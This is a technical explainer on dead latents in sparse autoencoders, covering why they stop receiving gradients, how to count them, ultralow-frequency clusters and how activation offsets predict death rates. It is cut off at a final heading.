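# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders: causes, measurement, prevention and revival

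## What a dead latent is and why it stays dead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network to break those activations into parts that a person can understand. Each unit in its single hidden layer is called a latent. A given latent is zero on most inputs. When it is above zero, it fires and adds its own direction to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. A dead latent is one that has not fired on any input within a stated window of data, so the number of dead latents depends on the window's length. Some dead latents fired for a while before stopping, and others have never fired.

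The share of latents that are dead varies widely with the network and the design of the SAE. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on a range of networks. They found almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a network that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% for standard SAEs with about 4,000 latents. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports dead shares from 0.5% to 17.6% for four SAE designs on the same layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, with only one run per design.

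### Why researchers train sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are a poor unit for studying a neural network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so seeing it fire tells you little about what the model is processing. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in activation space that overlaps with the others.

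If that is right, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, and an SAE has to recover both the directions and the weights. There are more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many weighted sums produce the same vector. Sparsity makes the problem tractable because training favours a sum that uses only a few directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Within a year, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Researchers hope to monitor a model for a particular concept, or change its behaviour by turning one latent up or down.

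Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every concept, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Neither point affects the arithmetic of dead latents, which follows from the SAE's equations regardless of what the directions mean.

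### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector and let the SAE have $n$ latents, where $n$ (the dictionary size) is usually several times the length of $x$ or more. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector $w_i$, a decoder vector $v_i$ and a bias $c_i$ of its own. All latents share one further bias vector, $b$, which the SAE subtracts from the input and adds back at the end:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i) = \max(0, a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i v_i$$

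The number $a_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $z_i$ is its activation, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Most papers stack the encoder vectors into a matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the decoder vectors into $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$.

Training lowers a loss. For the ReLU SAE of Bricken and colleagues it is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared length of the residual error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations and pushes most of them to zero; $\lambda$ sets its strength. Training also keeps every decoder vector $v_i$ at length 1. Otherwise, halving every $z_i$ and doubling every $v_i$ would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of latents in use.

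Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. L0, the average number of latents that fire per input, is therefore $k$, and the loss is only $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. This removes the need to tune $\lambda$ and avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks every positive activation, including those that should be large. Their encoder also drops $c_i$, which made no difference to the final error.

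### The gradient on one latent

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Take a single input and a single latent. The decoder vector $v_i$ enters the loss only through the product $z_i v_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = -2\, z_i\, e$$

The encoder vector affects the loss through a chain: $w_i$ changes $a_i$, which changes $z_i$, which changes the loss. The three derivatives along the chain are

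$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\, e \cdot v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a_i} = H(a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial w_i} = x - b$$

where $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Their product is the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, e \cdot v_i)\, H(a_i)\, (x - b)$$

The latent's own bias $c_i$ has the same gradient without the last factor.

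When the latent does not fire on an input, $z_i = 0$ and $H(a_i) = 0$, so both gradients are exactly zero, however large the error is. Training averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, so a latent that fires on nothing in the batch gets no update from it. The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change to the weights, and a tiny change to a silent latent's weights does not affect the loss, even though a large enough change to $w_i$ might well make the latent fire and lower the loss.

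For TopK, $\lambda$ is zero and $H(a_i)$ becomes a switch that is 1 for the top $k$ latents and 0 for the rest. Except at ties, a small enough change in the weights does not change which latents are in the top $k$, so the same conclusion holds.

A silent latent still gets no gradient when the encoder and decoder share one vector. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the gradient is then a sum of two terms, one multiplied by the activation and the other by the step function, and both are zero when the latent is silent. *Interference Beyond Geometry* derives the same result in a similar way, yet its SAEs with shared vectors had almost no dead latents. This is probably because few latents fell permanently silent in the first place, since the gradient could not have revived them.

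### A worked example

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the data consist of two inputs, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The SAE has three latents, all biases start at zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$. On the input $(2, 1)$, the reconstruction is $(2, 0.5)$, so the residual error is $(0, 0.5)$. The gradients before the step that restores decoder vectors to length 1 are as follows.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Pre-activation | Activation | Decoder gradient | Encoder gradient |
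|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, −2) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) | (−1.8, −0.9) |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Latent 3 could be useful here because its decoder vector points partly along the error, with $e \cdot v_3 = 0.4$. The first factor of its encoder gradient is $0.1 - 0.8 = -0.7$, but the step function is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Without the step function, the gradient would be $-0.7 \times (2, 1) = (-1.4, -0.7)$, and descent would push $w_3$ the opposite way, towards the input, until the latent fired.

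On the input $(1, 1)$, latent 3 has a pre-activation of −1.4 and again receives no gradient. Both entries of its encoder vector are negative, so no input with positive coordinates can make it fire while $b$ and $c_3$ stay at zero.

### Two ways to be silent

Latent 3 is dead-by-ReLU: its pre-activation is negative on every input. This can happen in any SAE with a ReLU or a similar threshold.

TopK can also cause a latent to die. If we keep the same three latents but drop the penalty and set $k = 1$, the pre-activations are 2, 0.5 and −2 on the first input, and 1, 0.5 and −1.4 on the second. Latent 1 ranks highest both times, so the reconstructions are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the residual error is $(0, 1)$ on each input. Latent 2's decoder vector is $(0, 1)$, so it could remove the whole error, but it never fires and never gets a gradient. It is dead-by-TopK, meaning that its pre-activation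 is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest.

Simon and colleagues, who draw this distinction, note that other designs have looser versions of the same thing. For instance, a JumpReLU SAE replaces the zero threshold with a learned one for each latent, and a latent can end up below its threshold on every input.

### What can bring a silent latent back

A dead latent's pre-activation is $a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i$. The input $x$ comes from the network under study, which SAE training does not change. The latent's $w_i$ and $c_i$ get no gradient, though an optimiser such as Adam can keep moving them for a while after the last firing because it carries over momentum from earlier steps. After that movement dies away, training can change $a_i$ only through the shared bias $b$, which gets a gradient both directly from the reconstruction and from every latent that fires.

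In the worked example with the L1 penalty, the gradient on $b$ is $(-0.1, -0.55)$ on both inputs. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate 0.001 moves $b$ by $(0.0001, 0.00055)$, which raises latent 3's pre-activation by 0.0005. The latent needs a rise of 1.4 before it fires on the nearer input. That would take 2,800 steps if the gradient on $b$ stayed constant, but the gradient will change as latents 1 and 2 learn to remove the error that produces it. The same movement of $b$ also lowers the pre-activations of latents 1 and 2, so reviving one latent this way can stop another from firing.

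Changes in other latents can also revive a latent that is dead-by-TopK, though they are not guaranteed to. Its own weights can stay the same, because it only needs to outrank the latent now in $k$-th place on some input. With $k = 1$, for example, latent 2 would fire on the input $(1, 1)$ as soon as latent 1's pre-activation there fell below 0.5.

Simon and colleagues tested this account on synthetic activations with a large constant offset, which makes many latents start out dead. They let $b$ learn in some runs and froze it in others. In both cases, most dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps, mainly because live latents reduced their own activations. The number of dead-by-ReLU latents fell slowly when $b$ could learn, and had still not reached zero after 2 million steps. When $b$ was frozen, these latents never revived. Synthetic data cannot show how often each kind of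 death occurs in practice, but the frozen runs test the algebra directly, and they revealed no way for a latent with a permanently negative pre-activation to revive without a change in $b$.

Reviving a dead latent any faster requires either overwriting its weights or adding a loss term that gives it a gradient.

### What a dead latent costs

The presence of a dead latent does not harm the reconstruction. It contributes $0 \times v_i$ to $\hat{x}$ and nothing to the L1 penalty, and under TopK it takes up none of the $k$ places. Deleting latent 3 from the example would leave every reconstruction unchanged. The drawback is losing what the latent could have contributed if it were alive.

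Dead latents reduce the number of concepts an SAE can represent. Simon and colleagues calculate that an SAE with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts. If the activations contain more than that, some live latents may have to represent several concepts at once, which is the problem the SAE was meant to solve. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. A larger dictionary does not reliably solve the problem. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), going from about 16,000 latents to 49,000 on the language model Qwen3-8B left a larger share of them dead.

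Reconstruction is also worse for the same reason. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures, and that the error was substantially higher than in SAEs of the same nominal size where most latents survived. Bricken and colleagues found that reviving dead latents during training lowered the loss and produced more latents that looked interpretable, although they say they did not rigorously ablate their training choices.

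Dead latents also waste compute, because the SAE has to calculate a latent's pre-activation before it can set the latent to zero. Gao and colleagues wrote code that exploits sparsity nearly everywhere else, but the encoder's forward pass was still much of the total work. With activations of length 768 and 32,768 latents, that pass takes about 25 million multiplications per token. If 70% of the latents are dead, about 17.6 million of those multiplications are spent on pre-activations that the next step discards.

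### The order of work

Dead latents rarely recover quickly on their own, so it makes sense to try prevention before revival. Someone training an SAE first needs a count of dead latents, and a definition of "dead" that makes the count comparable with other people's. The next step is to check the activations, because a large constant offset, or variance confined to a few directions, can leave latents silent before training starts. Both are easy to measure. Training settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty come next, followed by the dictionary size, which is easier to choose once the avoidable deaths are gone. Revival methods are for the latents that still die. The last step is to evaluate the SAE as a whole, because a latent can fire regularly and still not be useful.

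## Counting dead latents

No finite sample can prove that a latent will never fire, so a count of dead latents means little without the window of data used to measure it. Published windows differ by a factor of about a thousand.

### The windows in use

Bricken and colleagues checked at four points in training for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. Each step used 8,192 activation vectors, so the window was about 102 million activation vectors. A few months later, the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gave a window of only 2 million tokens for ghost gradients, a method that adds a training signal for dead latents.

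The most common window, 10 million tokens, comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They applied it at the end of training to three SAEs for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues adopted the same window and also used it during training to decide which latents to try to revive. Simon and colleagues used 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples to measure the dead share they report. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it never fires across the evaluation set, so its window is the size of that set.

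The windows differ partly because the counts are used for different things. Bricken and colleagues overwrote the weights of every latent they flagged, so a wrong flag destroyed a working latent and a long window was prudent. Ghost gradients only add a term to the loss, so a wrong flag does less harm. This would justify the shorter window, though Anthropic does not explain the choice.

Windows can also be measured in training steps. Gao and colleagues mostly used 131,072 tokens per step, so 10 million tokens pass in about 76 steps. Simon and colleagues used 4,096, so 256,000 examples pass in about 63. The two windows differ 39-fold in tokens but span a similar number of weight updates. The number of updates matters because a latent that fired early in the window and then died still counts as live. Bricken and colleagues' window spans 12,500 updates, which leaves much more room for this error.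 After training, the weights no longer change, so only the number and choice of tokens matter.

### How often a count is wrong

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The probability that it stays silent through $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has $p = 10^{-7}$. With a 10-million-token window, $pN = 1$, and the chance of wrongly calling the latent dead is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. With a 2-million-token window, $pN = 0.2$ and the chance is 82%. The table shows this calculation for each window at three firing frequencies.

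| Source of the window | Tokens or examples | Fires once in 100,000 | Fires once in 1 million | Fires once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, held-out | 100,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Simon and colleagues, training | 256,000 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| Anthropic, ghost gradients | 2 million | under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |
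| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens has about a 95% chance of firing at least once in a window of $3/p$ tokens, since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. For a window of 10 million tokens, a latent needs to fire at least 3 times per 10 million tokens on average to have that chance. If an SAE has 10,000 latents that each fire once per 10 million tokens on average, a 10-million-token count will wrongly include about 3,700 of them among the dead, and a 2-million-token count about 8,200.

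How much this matters depends on how rarely the live latents fire. The average firing frequency is L0 divided by the dictionary size, because L0 is the sum of the latents' individual frequencies. The standard SAE of Simon and colleagues has 8,192 latents with 64 active per example, so the average latent fires on 0.8% of examples, or about 780 times in 100,000. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues has 33.6 million latents with fewer than 300 active per token, so its average latent fires at most 90 times in 10 million tokens, and less than once in 100,000. The 100,000-example window is reasonable for the small SAE but would be useless for the large one.

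Simon and colleagues also checked their window by recounting with more and more examples. The dead share levelled off at about 100,000 examples for language, vision and biological models. Their derivation for untrained SAEs helps explain why. If a latent's pre-activation follows a normal distribution, its highest value in 10,000 examples is about 3.72 standard deviations above its mean. That rises only to 4.26 in 100,000 examples and 4.75 in a million. Going from 100,000 examples to a million therefore mainly reclassifies latents whose mean pre-activation is between 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations below zero, which is a narrow band.

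### Thresholds instead of silence

Some definitions count a latent as dead if it fires only rarely. Barez and colleagues give a firing frequency below 0.01% as an example, but say the threshold should vary with the case. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also gives $10^{-4}$ as typical, but its wording is unclear about whether this is a threshold for how often a latent fires or how strongly.

A fixed frequency threshold overcounts dead latents in large dictionaries. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, the firing frequencies add up to less than 300, so at most 300 / 0.0001 = 3 million latents, or 9% of the dictionary, can fire on 0.01% of tokens or more. A 0.01% threshold would therefore count at least 91% of latents as dead, whereas Templeton and colleagues counted about 65% with their 10-million-token window. The extra latents do fire, and falling below the threshold is not enough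 reason to think them useless.

### Latents that fire in bursts

The formula assumes that firings are independent, but a latent's firings can cluster within documents. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that responds to long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, as used for DNA sequences. Such a latent may fire on dozens of tokens in a row and then not fire again for millions of tokens.

If a latent fires on one token in 100,000, always in runs of 50, a run begins on average once every 5 million tokens. We therefore expect two runs in 10 million consecutive tokens, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. If the latent fired independently on each token, that chance would be $e^{-100}$.

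The solution is to take a few tokens from each of many documents. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each context (a passage the language model processes at once) for training, but only 10 for the sample they used for visualisations. A 10-million-token window covers 40,000 contexts at 250 tokens each, or a million at 10 each.

### The histogram of firing frequencies

The dead share counts each latent only as dead or alive. A histogram of firing frequencies also shows how often latents fire, and Bricken and colleagues used it as one of their main guides when choosing between training methods. A latent's firing frequency is the number of tokens on which it is above zero, divided by the total number of tokens. The histogram plots how many latents fall in each interval of the base-10 logarithm of this frequency. The logarithm is necessary because useful latents in the same SAE can differ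 in frequency by a factor of a thousand or more, so on a linear scale nearly all of them would fall in the first bar.

Zero has no logarithm, so a histogram of log firing frequencies needs a separate bar for latents that never fired. People often add a tiny constant to every frequency before taking logs, which puts these latents in a spike at an arbitrary position on the far left. The spike shows the share of latents that were dead for the window. To its right there is often a hump of latents that fire extremely rarely, and further right a hump of latents that fire at more useful rates.

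The lowest nonzero frequency the histogram can show is one firing in the whole sample, or $1/N$, and the histogram is unreliable near that limit. If a group of latents all have a true frequency of $10^{-7}$ and the sample has 10 million tokens, 37% of them will land in the spike, 37% will fire once, and 26% will fire more often. With 100 million tokens, each would fire about 10 times, give or take 3, and the group would show up as a hump.

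This gives a quick check on the dead count. If very few latents fired only one to three times, a somewhat longer window would probably not change the count much. If many did, some of the latents in the spike probably fire just as rarely and happened not to fire in this window.

Bricken and colleagues looked in particular at how many useful latents the SAE had found and the lowest firing frequency among them. They kept finding more latents and rarer ones as they made the dictionary larger, which suggested that even the largest had not captured everything in a small one-layer model. They describe the match between these numbers and their own impression of quality as anecdotal.

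### The ultralow-frequency cluster

Bricken and colleagues expected each latent to be either meaningful or completely dead, but many were neither. In one of their runs, the histogram had a hump near $10^{-5}$ and a second near $10^{-7}$, which they named the ultralow density cluster. Almost all the latents in the first hump were interpretable and almost none in the ultralow density cluster were, although this too was an informal judgement.

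In small experiments, a gap often separated the humps perfectly. With many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the humps often overlapped, and frequency alone was not enough to distinguish rare useful latents from useless ones. Bricken and colleagues then plotted frequency together with each latent's bias, $c_i$, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors, $w_i \cdot v_i$. In this three-dimensional plot, the useful latents formed a clearly separate group.

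A large negative bias holds the pre-activation down, so only an unusual input can make the latent fire. The dot product $w_i \cdot v_i$ measures how strongly the latent responds to the direction $v_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction. If it is near 1, adding one unit of $v_i$ to the input raises the pre-activation by about one, and the latent can put roughly the right amount of $v_i$ into the reconstruction. If it is near 0, the amount of $v_i$ in the input has almost no effect on whether the latent fires.

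In the plotted run, the useful latents had dot products close to 1. The latents in the ultralow cluster had large negative biases and dot products spread widely around 0.

Longer training killed more of the ultralow latents. This raises the dead share without making the SAE worse, since those latents were already doing almost nothing. An SAE with a low dead share can also have many latents that are dead for practical purposes.

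### Nanda's replication

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens of activations from another one-layer language model. None of the latents were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The firing frequencies of these latents formed a peak clearly separate from the rest, and the latents did not look interpretable.

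Nanda compares this with the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, which had 4,096 latents.

| | Latents | Dead | Ultralow | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4,096 | 4% | 7% | about 3,650 |
| Nanda | 16,384 | 0% | about 60% | about 6,550 |

Nanda's SAE is the better of the two by dead share. But it has four times as many latents as the other SAE and less than twice as many outside the ultralow cluster. Nanda was unsure why the results differed, and suggested that his simpler way of resetting rare latents might be responsible.

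The ultralow latents contributed little. Nanda replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the language model still predicted the next token, on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them intact scores 100%. The SAE scored 92% with the ultralow latents and 91% without them.

The encoder vectors in the ultralow cluster were nearly identical. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average encoder vector was above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. The decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. A second SAE with a different random seed had a cluster with almost the same average encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96), so the direction was not specific to one initialization. Nanda then trained an SAE whose weights had to be perpendicular to that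 direction, and a new ultralow cluster formed around another one. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later attributed the cluster to the L1 penalty, which kills off latents before they learn a useful direction.

The formula $e^{-pN}$ still gives the right error for each latent, but this similarity means the errors are no longer independent. If thousands of latents fire on the same few inputs, a sample that lacks those inputs will make them all look dead, and two samples of the same size can give very different shares of dead latents.

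A fixed cut-off also stopped working when latent frequencies shifted during training. Nanda reset all latents with a frequency below $10^{-5}$ every 120 million tokens. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the cluster began to drift upwards and then passed $10^{-5}$, so the resets no longer applied to it. By the end, most of it lay between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$, still as a separate hump.

The exact proportions may not carry over to other SAEs. A bug let Nanda's decoder vectors change length, which he says may have affected the results. In a later comment, he reports that SAEs for a two-layer model, trained with the same settings but on a different set of activations, mostly had truly dead latents and fairly few ultralow ones. Useless latents can still turn up in either group, so a count needs to cover both.

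### A measuring procedure

**Data.** The count should use frozen SAE weights and activations held out from training, with the same layer and preprocessing as in training. The text should have the same mix of sources as the training data, because a latent for Python code will look dead on a sample of English prose. The sample should include about 10 tokens from each context.

**Number of tokens.** Ten million tokens is a good default because it allows comparison with Gao and colleagues and with Templeton and colleagues. For a very large dictionary, or to see a cluster of firing rates near $10^{-7}$, 100 million is better. That is about 1% of the 8 billion activation vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained. It helps to record the position of the first token on which each latent fires. The dead share for any shorter window is then the share of latents that have not fired by the end of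 that window, so a single pass shows whether the count has levelled off. Repeating the count on a second sample shows whether the result depends on a few unusual inputs.

To find out why a latent is dead, one can record its highest pre-activation before the TopK step, as well as its number of firings. A latent with no firings is dead-by-ReLU if its highest pre-activation is zero or below, and dead-by-TopK if it is above zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, the same test can be used to find latents that are sometimes positive but never reach their learned threshold. In a plain ReLU SAE, every dead latent is dead-by-ReLU.

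Counting dead-by-TopK and dead-by-ReLU latents separately can reveal changes that the total hides. When Simon and colleagues trained an SAE on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 79 percentage points during one phase of training, while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76. The total would have shown a drop of only 3 points. Some published shares overlap, however, so adding them would count some latents twice. For example, Simon and colleagues' formulas for untrained SAEs approach 50% dead-by-ReLU and over 99% dead-by-TopK when the activations have an extreme constant offset. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the dead-by-TopK share must include latents that are also dead-by-ReLU.

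**What to publish.** A reader needs these numbers to compare one SAE with another:

- the dictionary size, L0, and the data used for the count
- the number of tokens and the number of contexts they came from
- the dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK shares, as separate groups
- the histogram of firing frequencies, or at least the median and quartiles
- the share of latents in an ultralow cluster, if there is one, and the cut-off used to define it

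*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also reports the mean firing frequency, but this is L0 divided by the dictionary size. The median is more informative, because a few very active latents can raise the mean while most latents hardly fire. The cut-off for the ultralow cluster should sit in the gap between the humps in each SAE's firing-frequency distribution. If there is no gap, the dot product of encoder and decoder vectors is probably a better guide than the bias. A reader who re-plotted Nanda's SAE in a comment under the post found dot products much like those Bricken and colleagues found, but did not find larger negative biases in the ultralow cluster.

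## Before training: activations with a large constant offset

Many of the latents counted as dead were already dead before the first training step. Simon and colleagues discovered this while trying to explain why identical SAEs left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 and 72% dead on AlphaFold3. The dead share also varied within a single network. In ESM3, a protein language model, it ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, with the same SAE and settings. The type of network therefore couldn't fully explain the difference, and something in the activations had to vary between layers.

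The layers with many dead latents turned out to share a pattern. A few dimensions of the activation vector had large values on every token, and those values hardly changed. No dimension of GPT-2's activations stood out in this way. (Work on outliers in neural networks often concerns something else, individual tokens with unusually large activations. Those matter here too, but mainly because they distort the measurements.)

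On these layers, most latents already failed to fire with their random initial weights, before the SAE had received any gradient. Simon and colleagues had first suspected that the large dimensions were corrupting the gradients and slowly breaking the encoder, but that could not have caused these initial failures.

### Shift and signal

Suppose the first dimension of the activations is about 1,000 on every token, and 100 other dimensions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Before training, the SAE's biases are all zero, so a latent's pre-activation is $w_i \cdot x$. If the first entry of $w_i$ is 0.01, the first dimension adds 10 to the pre-activation on every token. The combined contribution of the other dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1, because $w_i$ has length 1. The sum is practically always positive, so the latent fires on practically every token. If the first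 entry is −0.01, the sum stays near −10 and the latent never fires.

Any set of activations splits in the same way. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. Then

$$a_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the shift, which is the same for every input, and the second is the signal, which depends on the input. If the shift is much larger than the signal, the random draw of $w_i$ determines before training whether the latent always fires or never does.

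The offset ratio measures how large shifts are compared with signals:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. In the example, $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is 1,000 and $\lVert \sigma \rVert$ is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so $\gamma$ is 100. The offset can be in one dimension or spread over several and give the same $\gamma$. For example, ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each give $\mu$ about the same length as one dimension with a mean of 1,000.

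### The death rate with ReLU

The value of $\gamma$ is enough to predict what share of latents will start out dead-by-ReLU. The derivation has four steps.

Each encoder vector starts as a random unit vector. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The dot product of such a vector with any fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Across latents, the shifts $w_i \cdot \mu$ therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.

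The squared length of $x - \mu$ averages $\lVert \sigma \rVert^2$, the sum of the variances of all the dimensions. By the same rule, a typical signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, so shifts spread $\gamma$ times as widely as signals.

A latent with a negative shift survives if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one input. Suppose we check $N$ inputs, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The expected number of inputs with a signal more than $C$ standard deviations above zero is $N(1 - \Phi(C))$. Setting this number to 1 gives

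$$C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Simon and colleagues use $N = 100{,}000$ held-out examples, which gives $C = 4.26$. A latent counts as dead if its shift is below $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.

The last step is to find the share of shifts that are this low. We divide the threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts, and $\sqrt{d}$ cancels:

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

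The formula applies equally to AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and to networks with 4,096, because $d$ cancels. The predicted share is zero with no offset and approaches 50% with an extreme one, because then only the sign of the shift matters and half of all random directions point away from $\mu$.

### The death rate with TopK

With TopK, the bar for firing is the $k$-th largest pre-activation on the input instead of zero. When $\gamma$ is large, shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly change their order, and nearly the same $k$ latents win every time. The bar is then roughly the shift that only a fraction $k/n$ of the latents exceed. In standard deviations of the shifts, it is

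$$t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

A latent can still clear the bar if its shift is no more than $C$ signal standard deviations below it. The share that cannot is

$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This is the total dead share, including the dead-by-ReLU latents, so the share that is dead-by-TopK alone is the difference between the two formulas.

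For example, if $\gamma = 15$, $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, the shifts have a standard deviation of 15, with everything measured in units of the signal's standard deviation. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is below −4.26, which is 0.284 standard deviations below the average shift. This is true of 39% of latents. For TopK, $k/n$ is 1/128, so $t_k$ is 2.42 and the bar is at $2.42 \times 15 = 36.3$. To reach it, a latent needs a shift of at least $36.3 - 4.26 = 32.0$, which is 2.14 standard deviations above the average, and about 98% of latents fall short. Of the 8,192 latents, roughly 3,180 are dead-by-ReLU, 4,880 are dead-by-TopK, and 130 can fire.

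AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15. Simon and colleagues found that about 98% of latents were dead at the start of training on both.

The next table gives the predictions for other values of $\gamma$, with the same $k$, $n$ and $C$.

| $\gamma$ | Dead-by-ReLU | Total dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
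| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

TopK is far more sensitive to a moderate offset than ReLU is. A larger dictionary hardly helps. With 32,768 latents instead of 8,192 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives about 150 latents able to fire instead of 130, because a latent needs a higher pre-activation to rank in the top k when there are more latents.

### Testing the formulas

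To check that the offset causes the deaths, Simon and colleagues generated synthetic activations with 50 dimensions. Each was a weighted sum of 5 directions from a fixed set of 100, plus a constant in one dimension. They varied $\gamma$ from about 1 to 50 by changing the constant. The share of dead latents rose with each increase in $\gamma$. The ReLU formula matched the results closely throughout, but the TopK formula was accurate only above a $\gamma$ of about 3. Below that, the signal can still reorder the latents, so the threshold for entering the top K changes from input to input.

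They also kept the offset fixed and changed the standard deviation of the other dimensions. The death rates followed the same curves, which confirms that they depend on the ratio and not on the size of the offset alone. They then varied the dictionary size from 10 to 100 times the input dimension, and $k$ from 5 to 100. The share of dead latents rose with $\gamma$ for every combination.

Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the initial dead share on real activations from 454 layers of 19 networks for text, images, proteins and DNA. Without any fitted parameters, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, where 1 would mean that sorting the layers by $\gamma$ also sorts them perfectly by dead share. Neighbouring layers of a network tend to be similar, so the 454 layers amount to far fewer than 454 independent tests. A rank correlation also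 tests only the order of the layers, not the accuracy of the predicted dead shares, and on some layers the formula predicts too many deaths.

The error comes from assuming that signals follow a normal distribution. If extreme signals are more common than a normal distribution predicts, some latents with strongly negative shifts will still fire occasionally. On layer 8 of ESM3, the largest signal for one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations, close to the predicted 4.3. On layer 29 it was 8.3, and the median over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. Replacing 4.26 with 8.0 in the formula lowers the predicted dead-by-ReLU share at $\gamma = 15$ from 39% to 30%. This correction is about the right size, since the affected layers of ESM3 and of a related protein model had 5% to 15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted.

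Simon and colleagues recommend calculating the excess kurtosis of each activation dimension, which can reveal these layers in advance. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. They found the formula to be a close approximation when excess kurtosis was below about 0.3, as it was on most layers. Above that, the formula is still useful as an upper bound.

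### Why training is too slow to fix it

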